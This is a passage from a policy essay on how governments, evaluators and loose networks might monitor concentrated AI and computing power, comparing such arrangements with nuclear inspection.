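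Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had raised a related objection to the September essay, although he favours regulation. He asked whether the industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

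The objection matters especially to anyone worried about concentrated power, because if only the richest companies could afford the audits, the law would remove their competitors. Lawmakers could limit this by applying the duties only to companies above a high threshold of computing power and by having the monitor pay its own evaluators. The power to block training is a more serious problem, because it would give a government considerable control over who builds the strongest systems. A duty to admit evaluators carries much less of that danger, and Congress could pass it separately.

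Amodei's evaluators would also need a wider mandate. His proposals mainly concern models that are dangerous or improve too quickly. An evaluator could certify that a model was safe in both respects without checking who could secretly change its instructions.

Legislatures already have a cruder tool, the subpoena. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should want to see METR's full report. A subpoena can force a company to hand over evidence it would not volunteer. But it binds only companies under one country's law, and the legislators who receive the evidence may not want to share it abroad.

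### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Spy satellites helped inspectors in North Korea, but a nested monitor of AI power would have no equivalent. The intelligence services best able to find a hidden data centre or a secret military model belong mainly to the United States and China, where most of the known computing power is. Each country's services might gladly report on the other country, but they are unlikely to report that their own government has gained too much control over its citizens, and a service that knew of this might be helping the government do it.

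The IAEA has a milder version of this problem, since it inspects the recognised nuclear powers lightly. But its main task is to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, so it can do useful work without inspecting those powers closely. A monitor of AI power that overlooked the two leading countries would miss most of what it was meant to watch. For those countries it would have to rely on courts, audit offices, opposition politicians and employees, and where these are weak it would learn little. Tips from intelligence services could still help it decide where to look abroad.

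Nuclear inspectors also know what to look for, because they have a standard figure for the amount of material that makes roughly one bomb, and signed agreements that a country can violate. No treaty limits the share of the world's computing power that one company can hold. A 40% share might be harmless if customers could easily switch to another provider, while a 15% share might be dangerous if it were used to run a country's police.

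Even a threshold that a company sets for itself can be hard to apply, as METR and Anthropic found. The central body might do better with triggers than with limits. For instance, if one owner's share of computing power rose by five percentage points in a year, the central body would have to investigate, but not to find anything wrong. The number is arbitrary, but that matters less for a trigger than for a limit, because a badly chosen trigger mostly wastes time or starts an investigation late. A monitor's sudden loss of access should also trigger an investigation.

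AI models are also harder to track than uranium, which stays in one place unless somebody moves it. Anyone with a copy of a model and enough chips can run it elsewhere, so evaluators who inspect one copy cannot certify that no others exist. They could perhaps track the chips instead, but the first indicator already covers those.

### When a simpler arrangement would be better

A single statutory monitor would be the better choice where companies are the main worry and courts and a parliament keep the government under effective control. A law could require chip sellers and cloud companies to report large customers to one agency, with penalties for lying. Companies would probably share secrets more willingly with one agency than with half a dozen organisations with different computer security. If the agency missed something, everyone would know whom to blame. A small country that mainly wanted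 to know how much its ministries depended on a foreign supplier could give the job to its audit office and save a lot of money.

The arrangement works badly when the government is the suspect. A president who controlled the agency's budget and appointments could stop it from investigating the president's own AI systems, and the agency's legal monopoly on the evidence would then keep other monitors from getting it. A country should therefore be wary of creating such an agency if its courts would not protect the agency from this interference.

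A loose network needs no treaty or new law, so people can build one while governments are still arguing. It also suits a period in which nobody is sure what to measure, because several groups using different measures can find out which ones fail. An official body that had adopted pretraining loss as its sole measure in November 2026 would have had to defend that choice within two weeks. A loose network also has no central office for a hostile government to close.

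But no one has to answer a loose network, so a company can ignore all of its members. The members can also see only what companies publish or what employees are brave enough to tell them. The nested design is worth its extra cost when both companies and governments are plausible suspects and at least a few governments will write access into law. Those governments would not have to include the United States or China at first. A government that buys AI systems could make evaluation a condition of its contracts, and a company that wanted a contract would have to give evaluators access.
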